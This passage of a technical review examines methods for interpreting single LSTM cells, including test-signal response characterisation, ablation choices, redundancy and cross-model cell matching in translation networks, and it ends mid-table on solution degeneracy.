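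Before measuring similarity, MM-PHATE subtracts each cell's average over the sample inputs, separately at each time step. This removes anything a cell does in the same way for every input, so a cell that only counted time steps would have only noise left. The similarity measure also depends on sign, so two cells that carry the same signal with opposite signs are as far apart as possible.

Xie and colleagues' most informative result came from testing groups of cells they picked out using the map. They calculated how much each cell's position on the map varied over the time steps of a sequence. They found one group of cells that kept distinguishing early from late steps throughout training and another that largely stopped doing so. A reduced network with only the first group classified the reaches much more accurately than one with only the second. This is a form of ablation, which LSTMVis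 can't do. But the groups differed in size (12 and 8 cells), so a fair test would compare each with random groups of the same size.

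## Ranking cells by their responses to test signals

Searching text for matching passages works only if a person can recognise what the passages have in common, such as noun phrases, and a series of stock prices has no such phrases. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* by borrowing a method from control engineering. An engineer can learn how an unfamiliar motor behaves by feeding it a simple signal and recording the response. Hasani and colleagues did this with single LSTM cells, used the responses to rank the cells by their contribution to the network's output, and checked the ranking by ablation. Other researchers have ranked cells by their correlation with cells in separately trained networks, or by how much removing them harms verb agreement.

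### Cutting a cell out of the network

Hasani and colleagues turned to measurement because they lacked the mathematical guarantee of observability they would have preferred. A system is observable if some input makes its outputs differ when it starts from two different states. Theorems give conditions for this in plain recurrent networks, but the conditions are hard to derive for an LSTM because its gates multiply changing quantities together.

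To isolate a cell, they keep its input weights and its connections to itself and drop its connections from all the other cells. With the biases put back in, the input gate of the isolated cell is

$$i_t = \sigma(w_i x_t + u_i h_{t-1} + b_i),$$

where every symbol now stands for a single number, and the other gates and the candidate have the same form. In a layer of 128 cells, each cell normally has 512 recurrent connections coming in, 128 for each of its three gates and 128 for its candidate. Isolation leaves four.

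The isolated cell receives two test signals. One is a step, which is 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second half. The other is a sine wave. Hasani and colleagues take five measures from the responses:

| Measure | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | Final output minus the output before the step | Strength of the cell |
| Settling time | Steps from the jump until the output reaches 90% of its final response | Fast or slow cell |
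| Sine amplitude | Difference between the highest and lowest output | Strength of the cell |
| Sine frequency | The frequency with the most power in the output | Whether the cell changes the rhythm of the input |
| Correlation | $\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})$, for input $x$ and output $y$ | Whether the output moves with the input or against it |

Only the output change, taken without its sign, and the sine amplitude rank cells by contribution.

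Unlike a standard correlation coefficient, the correlation measure isn't divided by the size of the signals. If the output is a sine of height $A$ that lags the input by an angle $\varphi$, the sum over $T$ steps of whole cycles is $\frac{TA}{2}\cos\varphi$. A strong cell with a long lag can therefore score the same as a weak cell with no lag.

### A fast output from a slow memory

Suppose an isolated cell has $i = o = 1$ and $f = 0.9$ at every step, and its candidate is $\tanh(x_t)$. Before the jump, the candidate and the cell state are both 0. After it, the candidate is tanh(1), or 0.76, and $n$ steps later the cell state is

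$$c_n = \tanh(1)\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = \tanh(1)\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}.$$

The cell state $c_n$ approaches 7.62. It first reaches 90% of that value at $n = 22$, when $0.9^n$ falls below 0.1. The output $\tanh(c_n)$ approaches 1 and passes 0.9 after three steps.

| Steps after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_n$ | 0.76 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 4.96 | 6.78 | 6.87 |
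| Share of the final $c$ | 10% | 19% | 27% | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| $\tanh(c_n)$ | 0.642 | 0.895 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Hasani and colleagues define settling time by the cell's output, so this cell would count as fast even though its memory keeps filling up long after the output levels off.

The settling time also depends on the height of the step. If the input jumps to 0.1 instead of 1, the output of the same cell takes 18 time steps to settle. A linear system has the same settling time for steps of any height, because doubling the input doubles the response at every moment without changing its timing. An LSTM cell's response doesn't scale this way, so its settling time applies only to the particular signal used to measure it.

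The step also tests only a rise in the input. If the input returns to 0 after a long run at 1, the cell state in the example loses a tenth of its value per step, and the output takes 42 steps to fall to a tenth of its earlier value. A cell that switches on in three steps can therefore retain its input for much longer, so a single settling time is not enough to describe it.

### Digits, prices, carbon dioxide and proteins

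Hasani and colleagues trained LSTMs with 32 to 320 cells on four kinds of sequence. In sequential MNIST, the network reads a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, and then identifies the digit. In two other tasks, it forecasts S&P 500 stock prices and carbon dioxide levels at the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii. In the last task, it classifies the secondary structure of proteins, which is how each stretch of the chain folds.

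They began with a 64-cell MNIST network. By settling time, about 20 cells were fast and 10 were slow. They then ran the intact network on an image of a 6 and drew its cells in order of settling time. The fast cells reacted almost immediately and the slow cells somewhat later. This is the right kind of check because it uses measurements on isolated cells to predict how they behave in the whole network, but it relies on one digit and a comparison by eye.

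For the 128-cell networks, they report the mean of each measure over all cells, with its spread:

| Data | Settling time | Output change | Sine amplitude | Correlation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 9.83 ± 0.46 |
| S&P 500 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 2.86 ± 2.19 |
| Carbon dioxide | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 9.83 ± 0.08 |
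| Protein | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 2.07 ± 1.21 | 10.36 ± 1.65 |

The paper's text describes the protein cells as the fastest of the four networks, but its table shows that they have the longest mean settling time. Both could be true if most protein cells were very fast and a few were extremely slow, which is consistent with the large spread. A median would have resolved this, but the paper doesn't report one.

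Settling time is also a poor measure of memory. On MNIST, the mean settling time is 7 steps, a quarter of one row of pixels, but the network has to carry evidence from the top of the digit to the bottom.

Hasani and colleagues call a cell excitatory if its output rises with the input and inhibitory if it falls. They found a roughly even split in the 64-cell MNIST network, and about 44% to 56% in the three 128-cell networks trained on other data. But the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary, and random signs would also produce a split near one half. Whether a cell raises or lowers a network output depends on both its sign and its outgoing weights.

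They also found that almost 90% of the cells in the 64-cell network kept the sine wave's frequency nearly unchanged, and took this as a sign that the cells transform their input linearly. This is weak evidence, because a cell that turned the sine wave into an abrupt on–off signal would keep the same dominant frequency while being far from linear.

### Where ablation agreed with the ranking

The main test was to knock out one cell at a time in the 128-cell networks and record how the error changed. The error was the share of wrong answers for the two classification tasks and the mean absolute error for the two forecasts.

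| Data | Effect of removing single cells |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Largest for cells with a large output change, in either direction, or a large sine amplitude |
| Carbon dioxide | Same pattern as MNIST |
| S&P 500 | Larger for cells 1–40 and 100–128 in order of output change, and for cells 120–128 in order of amplitude |
| Protein | Flat across all cells |

The MNIST and carbon dioxide results support the ranking, but the stock result supports it only in part. When the cells are ranked by output change, the groups at the two ends contain 69 of the 128 cells, so more than half the network counts as important by this measure.

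Hasani and colleagues also count the flat protein result as a success, because they say the measures had predicted roughly equal contributions. Their own averages don't fit that reading well. Sine amplitude varied much more between cells in the protein network than in the carbon dioxide network, where they describe it as the same for most cells. If amplitude tracked contribution, removing different protein cells should have had clearly different effects. The flat result is better counted as a failure of the ranking.

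It is also hard to judge how well the ranking worked elsewhere, because the plotted curves are moving averages, apparently over 23 cells at a time. A row of 128 cells has room for only five or six such averages without overlap. If the effects of ablation were pure noise, the highest of five separate averages would still fall at the right-hand end one time in five, and there are eight curves, so some could peak there by chance. A very large rise would still stand out, and the paper describes the loss of accuracy on MNIST as dramatic.

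The paper does not report a rank correlation between the measures and the unsmoothed ablation effects. With 128 cells, a correlation above about 0.17 would be unlikely by chance, so even a weak relation would have been detectable. The paper also does not compare the ranking with a simpler one. An obvious candidate is the size of a cell's output weights multiplied by how much its $h$ varies on real data, which requires no test signals.

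### From a response to a contribution

Measuring a cell in isolation, even perfectly, leaves out most of what drives it. Isolation keeps only four connections, which might be the four least important. In the full network, other cells open and close the cell's gates, so a cell that barely responds alone may respond strongly when another cell opens its input gate.

The hand-built quotation cell from the first section is an awkward case for this method. A step input amounts to an unbroken row of quotation marks. The cell switches on at the first mark, off at the second and on again at the third, so its output never settles. The change in output is 0.76 if the row ends on an odd mark and 0 if it ends on an even one. In a novel, the same cell would hold steady for hundreds of characters.

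Proteins raise a related problem because amino acids are categories. A sequence of them can't rise and fall like a sine wave, as a price can, because there is no halfway point between two amino acids. The paper says that the test signals take account of the number of input channels, but it doesn't specify how one wave becomes a signal for a whole set of categories. This may partly explain why the protein ranking did worst.

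*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) also describes a way to test a trained LSTM with all its recurrent connections in place. The network reads ordinary input, such as a film review, until its state reaches its usual range. The experimenter then nudges the hidden state, sets all further input to zero and lets the network run. Because the cells remain connected, the response belongs to the layer as a whole. The procedure doesn't score each cell, but one could adapt it to do so by nudging one cell at a time.

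The ranking also omits how strongly the output layer weights each cell. Suppose cell A has a sine amplitude of 0.9 and an output weight of 0.1, and cell B has an amplitude of 0.2 and an output weight of 2. Ranking by amplitude puts A first, although A can move the output by only 0.09 and B can move it by 0.4. For small values, where tanh is almost linear, halving a cell's activity and doubling every weight applied to it would halve its amplitude but hardly affect the network.

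Hasani and colleagues found that sine amplitude falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of cells, and concluded that each cell contributes less in a larger network. Amplitude alone can't establish this, because common initialisation methods also give larger layers smaller weights, so part of the fall may be present before training starts. Measuring the amplitude in untrained networks of each size would show how much.

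The $1/N$ relationship also can't hold across the whole range. An LSTM output lies between −1 and 1, so its amplitude can't exceed 2. The mean amplitude for MNIST was 0.73 at 128 cells, so $1/N$ scaling would give 2.9 at 32 cells.

Hasani and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, writing that an LSTM's range of behaviour is "broad and cannot be fully captured by fundamental input sequences". They claim only that test signals reach practically useful parts of that range.

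### Setting a cell to zero or to its mean

Hasani and colleagues judged their ranking by ablation, so it matters how they ablated the cells. They write that they "knocked out" cells but don't specify the value that replaced them. The usual choices are zero and the cell's mean over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, separates a component's activity into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Setting the component to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its mean removes only the variation.

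Setting cells to zero can give very different results from setting them to their means, even for cells that carry identical information. Suppose a tenth of a novel is inside quotation marks. One cell has $h = 0.76$ inside quotations and 0 outside, and another has 0 inside and 0.76 outside. If we set both to zero, the first is wrong for a tenth of the text and the second for nine-tenths, so the second may appear far more important. If we set them to their means, 0.08 and 0.69, each is within 0.08 of its correct value outside quotations and badly wrong only inside them.

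Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that this example combines. Deletion removes information that the network would have used, and only this kind of damage measures how much the network depends on what the component carries. Spoofing gives the network false information, such as a signal that the text is inside a quotation, or a combination of values that never occurred in training.

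To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its prediction with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between them. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and each of those does at least as much harm as $a^*$.

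They tried this on GPT-2-small, a transformer, with sentences where the model has to choose the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing it with the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that replacing it with zero caused, and 33.0% of the damage that replacing it with the mean caused. About eight-ninths of its apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore spoofing.

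The order of the components also changed, which matters more for a ranking. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's activity with its value on a similar sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 when they replaced the activity with zero, 0.825 when they used the mean and 0.907 when they used the best constant.

In image classifiers, by contrast, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that holding a unit at its mean did more damage than holding it at zero (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). Their networks used ReLU units, which output exactly zero for any negative input, so the units often output zero but may rarely output their mean. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports more stable results with zero.

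The choice seems to matter more when the units' mean activity is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in grammatical agreement both ways in seven language models and correlated the two sets of accuracy losses. In five models, whose units had mean activity close to zero, the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means often lay well away from zero, it was only 0.541. For an LSTM, it would therefore help to know how far each cell's mean lies from zero. Finding the best constant also takes little computation here, since each of the 128 cells needs only one number.

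In the same study, removing the selected units by mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, and removing random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop would have occurred whichever units were removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger difference. Removing the five attention heads most important for a set of maths problems lowered the score by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. A ranking of LSTM cells needs a similar comparison with random cells before a drop after ablation is evidence that the ranking is good.

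### When another cell carries the same information

When cells are redundant, single-cell ablation can greatly understate their importance. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and two cells with the same information each add 4 to the correct answer's score. Together they give the correct answer a probability of $\sigma(8)$, or 0.9997. Removing one cell lowers the probability to 0.98 and raises the loss by only 0.018. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.693, about 19 times the sum of the two individual increases.

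Trained networks can contain redundant units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units one at a time and in pairs from a small digit classifier, and found pairs whose joint removal did more damage than their separate removals combined. In an LSTM, such redundancy would leave most of the 128 single-cell effects close to zero, so a ranking that correctly identified the cells holding the information would appear to have failed.

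Training can encourage such copies, for example through dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying information into just enough units. They trained digit classifiers with dropout on randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. Accuracy on the training data held up while they removed units up to the dropout share, so removing a single unit would have shown almost nothing. Beyond that share, accuracy fell much faster than in networks trained on true labels.

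Redundancy can even change a conclusion. Some image classifiers have selective units, which respond mainly to one class of image, and researchers have disputed whether these units matter. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that removing single units suggested that selective ones were no more important than others, whereas removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

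The flat protein curve could therefore mean that every cell contributes a little, or that several cells hold copies of everything important. It could also hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units in an image classifier contribute mainly to a few classes, so removing units can lower accuracy on one class while overall accuracy barely changes. Reporting the error for each type of protein structure would show whether the same happens here.

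To separate the first two explanations, an experimenter could remove cells cumulatively, starting with the largest sine amplitude, and plot the error after each removal, then repeat this in random orders. If amplitude identifies the main contributors, the error should rise sooner in the ranked order. The protein network is a good candidate for this test because Hasani and colleagues found that it overfitted heavily as they added cells, and Morcos and colleagues found that networks that memorise their data are unusually sensitive to cumulative ablation.

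### From ranking cells to building smaller networks

There is little sign that others took up the method for LSTMs. Hasani and colleagues released their code on 6 September 2018, and more than six years later Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed no later update. The method reappears mainly in Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which gives it a chapter under methods for interpreting networks after training. Most of the thesis is instead about designing networks that are easier to interpret from the start.

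The best-known result of that approach is a controller that steers a car to keep it in its lane, described in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020). It connects an image-processing network to just 19 control neurons with 253 connections, arranged on principles from the nervous system of a small worm. An LSTM did best on recorded driving data but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed the camera input.

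Lechner and colleagues, who cite Hasani's thesis but not the 2018 study of test signals, examined neurons while the controller was driving. They plotted each neuron's activity against the steering output, for 13 cells of their controller and 64 cells of an LSTM, and also displayed each neuron's time constant. In this design the time constant changes with the input, so a single settling time for each neuron would make little sense. They thus kept the earlier work's interest in fast and slow cells, but took their measurements from the intact network.

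AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani as saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". A plot of activity against steering is evidence only of correlation, but the controller is small enough to make stronger tests practical. An experimenter could clamp each of the 19 neurons in turn while the car drives in simulation, then ablate all 171 pairs to look for redundancy, compared with 8,128 pairs in a 128-cell LSTM.

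## Matching cells across separately trained translation models

Test signals rank a network's cells by how each one behaves alone. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) instead ranked a cell as important if other networks had learned a similar one. They reasoned that networks trained for similar jobs discover similar properties, so the cells they share are probably the ones that matter.

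### Eighteen networks that read English

Each of their networks has two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces a hidden state for every word. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time, drawing on a weighted average of the encoder's states at each step. Both have two layers of 500 cells, and the study concerns the cells in the encoder's top layer.

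Bau and colleagues trained these models on United Nations documents to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. They also trained auto-encoders, which read an English sentence and reproduce it. For each of the six output languages, they trained three models, each on a different set of 500,000 sentences, for 18 in total. Every encoder reads English, so researchers can run all 18 models on the same test sentences and compare their cells word by word.

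### Four ways to score a cell

Let $x_i^m$ be the values of cell $i$ in model $m$ over all the test words, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two such series. Two of the four scores look for single counterparts:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$
$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

Both find the cell's best match in each of the other models. MaxCorr keeps the highest of these correlations and MinCorr the lowest. The absolute value is there because a cell's sign is arbitrary. Two invented cells from a set of three models show how the scores can disagree:

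| Cell | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

MaxCorr ranks A first because one near-copy in another model is enough for a high score. MinCorr ranks B first because A has no close counterpart in model 3. With 18 models, MaxCorr uses the best match among the 8,500 cells in the other 17 models, while MinCorr depends on whichever of those models has the worst match.

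The third score, LinReg, uses linear regression to predict a cell from all 500 cells of another model, and ranks cells by mean squared error, lowest first. It can find a property that one network represents in a single cell and another spreads over many. But the score does not divide the error by the cell's variance, so a cell that hardly changes would score well even if nothing in the other network predicted it.

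Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares whole layers. It first applies PCA to each layer and keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. It then looks for a weighted sum of one layer's values and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \rho(a^\top x,\; b^\top y).$$

Each later pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. This produces a ranking of directions, each a mixture of cells.

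Suppose one network has two cells that store unrelated quantities $p$ and $q$ with equal variance, and another has two cells that store $p + q$ and $p - q$. The networks hold the same information, but no cell in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any cell in the other. LinReg predicts $p$ perfectly, as half the sum of the second network's cells, and SVCCA finds two correlations of 1.

### How much the translations suffered

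Bau and colleagues tested the rankings by ablation and measured the damage in BLEU points. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation, and it lowers the score if the output is too short.

They ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen cells to zero at every source word, and then ran the decoder. The cells could still influence the encoder while it read the sentence, so the test measures only the decoder's use of them.

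In an English–Spanish model, removing the top 50 cells (10%) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, whether the cells were ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Removing the top five SVCCA directions (1%) lowered it by 15 points, but this result isn't directly comparable with the others, because each direction mixes many cells and removing five directions can change most of the layer.

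Comparing the top-ranked cells with the bottom-ranked ones is also a fairly easy test, because a ranking that merely put the least active cells last would pass it. Like the ranking by test signals, these rankings need a comparison with random cells.

### Position, words, parentheses and tense

Bau and colleagues then examined what the top ten cells or directions in each ranking encode. They calculated how much of each cell's variance is explained by the word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word's identity. The table shows the number of cells for which each property explains more than half of the variance.

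| Ranking | Position | Word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

They suggest that position is simple enough for a few cells to hold, whereas a word's identity is often spread over many, which is why the scores that combine cells find it. Of the four cells in the "neither" column, cell 221 appears to be the best of all the cells at distinguishing the first word of a noun phrase from the rest of the phrase and from other words, with an accuracy of 79%.

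To find parenthesis cells, they looked in each of the 15 translation models for the cell that best predicts whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 models, one cell was clearly better than any other, with an F1 of 0.54 to 0.76, and MaxCorr ranked it among the top 40 of 500. In the other two, one French and one Arabic, the best cell (0.37 and 0.38) was only slightly better than the second best (0.35 and 0.36), so these networks may have no dedicated parenthesis cell. MinCorr ranked the 13 clear cells lower, between about 34th and 117th. This would be expected if a few networks lack a good counterpart, because MinCorr scores a cell by its worst match.

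One cell in an English–Arabic model was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". The encoder builds its word vectors from letters, so the cell could have been responding to word endings. But it was also negative on "held", which has no past-tense ending. It was wrongly weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos", which suggests that spelling had some influence.

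The best matches for this cell in the three French models had correlations of 0.48 to 0.69, ignoring sign. In the three Chinese models they were 0.18 to 0.51, and in the auto-encoders only 0.03 to 0.33. Chinese verbs do not usually mark tense, and a network that copies English can copy the verb without representing its tense. The strength of the match therefore seems to depend on how much the decoder needs information about tense.

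### Changing a verb's tense with one cell

To find out whether the decoder uses such cells for the property they seem to carry, Bau and colleagues clamped them in an English–Spanish model. They chose the encoder cells that best predicted a property of the corresponding Spanish word. At each source word they wanted to change, they set those cells to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are a cell's average values for the two tenses (or numbers, or genders) and $\beta$ sets the size of the push. The paper describes $\mu_1$ as the average for the value being changed. With a positive $\beta$ that would push the cell the wrong way, so either $\beta$ was negative or the labels are swapped. An attempt succeeded if the Spanish word aligned with the source word had the desired property.

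| Change | Cells clamped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the most successful setting, changing tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 85 stayed in the past tense and 311 ended up with no word in either tense. Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, 256 stayed in the present and 1,363 lost their tense. Modifying one cell nearly always removed the original tense, but it produced the other tense much less reliably.

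This is stronger evidence than a coloured sentence, because the output changed in a predictable way. How well it describes normal operation depends on how far the cell's value was changed. In the examples for other languages, Bau and colleagues changed the tense by setting a cell to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The hidden state of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, so the decoder never receives such values in ordinary use. The Spanish example needed a less extreme value, −3, but that is still outside the range.

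Clamping more than five cells did not improve the results for number and gender, and Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are more distributed than tense. Spanish grammar may also explain the gender result. A Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the network can change the gender only by choosing another noun. The model normally translated "parties" in "the interested parties" as the feminine "partes", but after clamping it used the masculine "partidos", which means political parties. Many nouns have no such alternative, so clamping would fail on them even in a network with a good gender cell.

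### Rankings based on linguistic labels

Several of the same researchers compared this approach with a more direct one. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear classifier to predict labels such as parts of speech from a network's cells, then ranked the cells by the size of their weights in the classifier. A penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero while still allowing weight to spread across groups of correlated cells.

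For comparison, they ranked the same cells by their best correlation with any cell in two other models. Their formula doesn't take the absolute value of the correlation, so it misses counterparts that are negatively correlated. If signs are random and a cell has one counterpart in each of the other two models, there is a one in four chance that the formula misses both.

The cross-model ranking still identified cells that the translation depended on. The encoders had about 2,000 cells, and removing the top 50 lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 for the bottom 50. Removing cells in the order of the label-based ranking did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. This makes sense because a cell can be useful for translation without encoding part of speech.

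Dalvi and colleagues also tried rankings that need only one model, such as ordering cells by variance. These shared fewer than 10% of their top 50 cells with the cross-model ranking, and removing cells in these orders did less damage. This partly addresses the worry about the baseline, since cross-model matching evidently does more than pick out the most active cells.

The classifiers are harder to interpret. A classifier that used the whole translation encoder tagged 93.5% of English words with the correct part of speech, but giving every word its most frequent tag, with no network, was right for 91.6%. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the top 10% of cells, it reached 89.1%, and on only the bottom 10% it reached 80.6%. Part-of-speech information was therefore available almost everywhere in the encoder, but much of it may have been about which word the network had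 just read.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with judging a ranking of cells by how well a classifier does with the top-ranked ones. First, the result depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. In some of their tests, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with the ranking made for it. Second, a classifier can decode information from cells even when the model doesn't depend on that information.

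The experiments used two multilingual transformers, mainly M-BERT, whose layers each have 768 cells. To test whether the model uses the top-ranked cells for a grammatical property, they changed those cells and checked whether the model predicted the same word with a different value of that property, such as "made" instead of "makes". A method that fits a bell curve to each cell generally gave the best decoding, especially with few cells, but in most cases the cells it chose were the least effective for changing the predictions. The most effective ranking for changing predictions ordered the cells by the difference between their average values for, say, masculine and feminine words.

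The test favoured the winning ranking. Antverg and Belinkov changed each cell in proportion to the difference between its two averages, so a ranking that puts the largest differences first also selects the cells that the intervention changes most. Moving every chosen cell by the same number of standard deviations would be fairer. Their main point doesn't depend on which ranking won, because ranking cells by decoding and ranking them by effect clearly gave different orders.

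In the same study, the result depended heavily on how the cells were changed. Setting 50 cells for Spanish gender to zero produced errors on 1% of words, none of them a simple change of gender. Shifting the values of the same cells produced errors on 49% of words, and on 37% of words the model gave the right word with the wrong gender. If many cells carry copies of the gender information, zeroing 50 leaves the other copies intact, but a large shift in 50 can outweigh them. The shift was large, up to eight times the difference between the averages for the top cell.

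### Why networks can share an unimportant cell

A cell's values depend on both the text and the network's training. Computing the correlations requires all the encoders to read the same sentences, so two cells that both respond to the word "the", or both drift steadily from the beginning of a sentence to its end, will correlate whether or not the decoder uses either of them.

Shared input is a bigger problem than chance when matching cells. Over 10,000 independent measurements, the best of 8,500 unrelated cells would reach a correlation of only about 0.04 by chance, but a shared input can produce much higher correlations, even without training. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used SVCCA to compare trained and untrained plain recurrent networks given the same inputs. Some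 trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained ones with a different activation function.

Models can also have cells in common because of their training text. Bau and colleagues found a cell that responds strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere. They interpret it as detecting list items, and United Nations resolutions are full of numbered paragraphs. Any network trained on such documents might acquire this cell, but it may do little for translating a novel.

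The top cells can't all be by-products of the common input, because removing 50 of them lowers the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. But the group could contain ten essential cells and forty by-products, and the published scores don't show which are which. Telling them apart would require removing cells both singly and in combinations, because one cell may compensate for the loss of another.

For position cells, some of the damage may also come from spoofing, where the ablation gives the model false information. Dalvi and colleagues show a position cell that is strongly negative at the beginning of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero at every word therefore signals the middle of the sentence throughout. This matters for MinCorr because its top ten cells are mostly position cells. Mean ablation would hardly help if the cell's mean is also near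 zero. A better check would replace the cell's values with those from another sentence of the same length, which would keep the position signal and remove everything else.

The auto-encoders are already a useful control for tense. They read the same kind of English but had no close counterpart to the tense cell, so the text alone does not explain it. They can't be a control for position or word identity, because copying a sentence requires both, but untrained encoders could be. The test would be to rank a trained network's cells by their best match in several untrained encoders, then remove the top 50. If this did as much damage as removing the top 50 from the original ranking, the matches would depend little on what the networks had learned.

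### Common dynamics in different cells

Two networks may do the same thing without having any cells in common, as when one stores $p$ and $q$ and the other stores $p + q$ and $p - q$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for what such networks still share. For each of three small tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, covering 96 configurations of LSTMs, GRUs, plain networks and one other gated design, with 30 random starts each.

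In one task, the network receives three input channels that are usually 0 but occasionally jump to +1 or −1. It has to report the last non-zero value on each channel, so there are eight possible combinations to remember. When the researchers compared the hidden states with SVCCA, the networks grouped by design and activation function.

They then compared the networks' fixed points, the states that do not change when the input is held constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, with unstable ones between them. The researchers started the network 100 times close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up, which gave a map of which points lead to which. These maps were very similar across all the designs, although the geometry was not.

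Some of this similarity follows from the task, because any successful network has to keep eight memories apart. The agreement on the unstable points, and on the routes from them to the stable ones, is less obvious. The comparison left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they were the most likely to work differently.

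In another task, the network had to add up one noisy input and ignore a second. Plain networks kept the running total along a single direction of the hidden state, while LSTMs and the other gated networks spread it over many more. Someone looking for matching single cells could easily miss that the two kinds of network were doing the same calculation.

Networks do not always need this arrangement to solve a task, however. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be predicted linearly from that of earlier networks. The later networks still solved standard tasks, but they kept information in patterns of activity that changed over time rather than at fixed points. Some did better under difficult test conditions unlike those in training.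 Common fixed points may therefore reflect what ordinary training tends to find first rather than what the task requires.

### How far networks trained on one task differ

Training can also lead to different solutions without any such penalty. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions in networks trained with identical settings. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some of the networks represented information by the timing of an oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) found several internal structures for one task, and warns that a feature seen in a single run may be an accident of that run.

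This variety is called solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured it in 3,400 plain tanh networks trained on four tasks. They compared the networks' weights, their dynamics and their behaviour on trials longer than those in training.

| As this increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
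|---|---|---|---|
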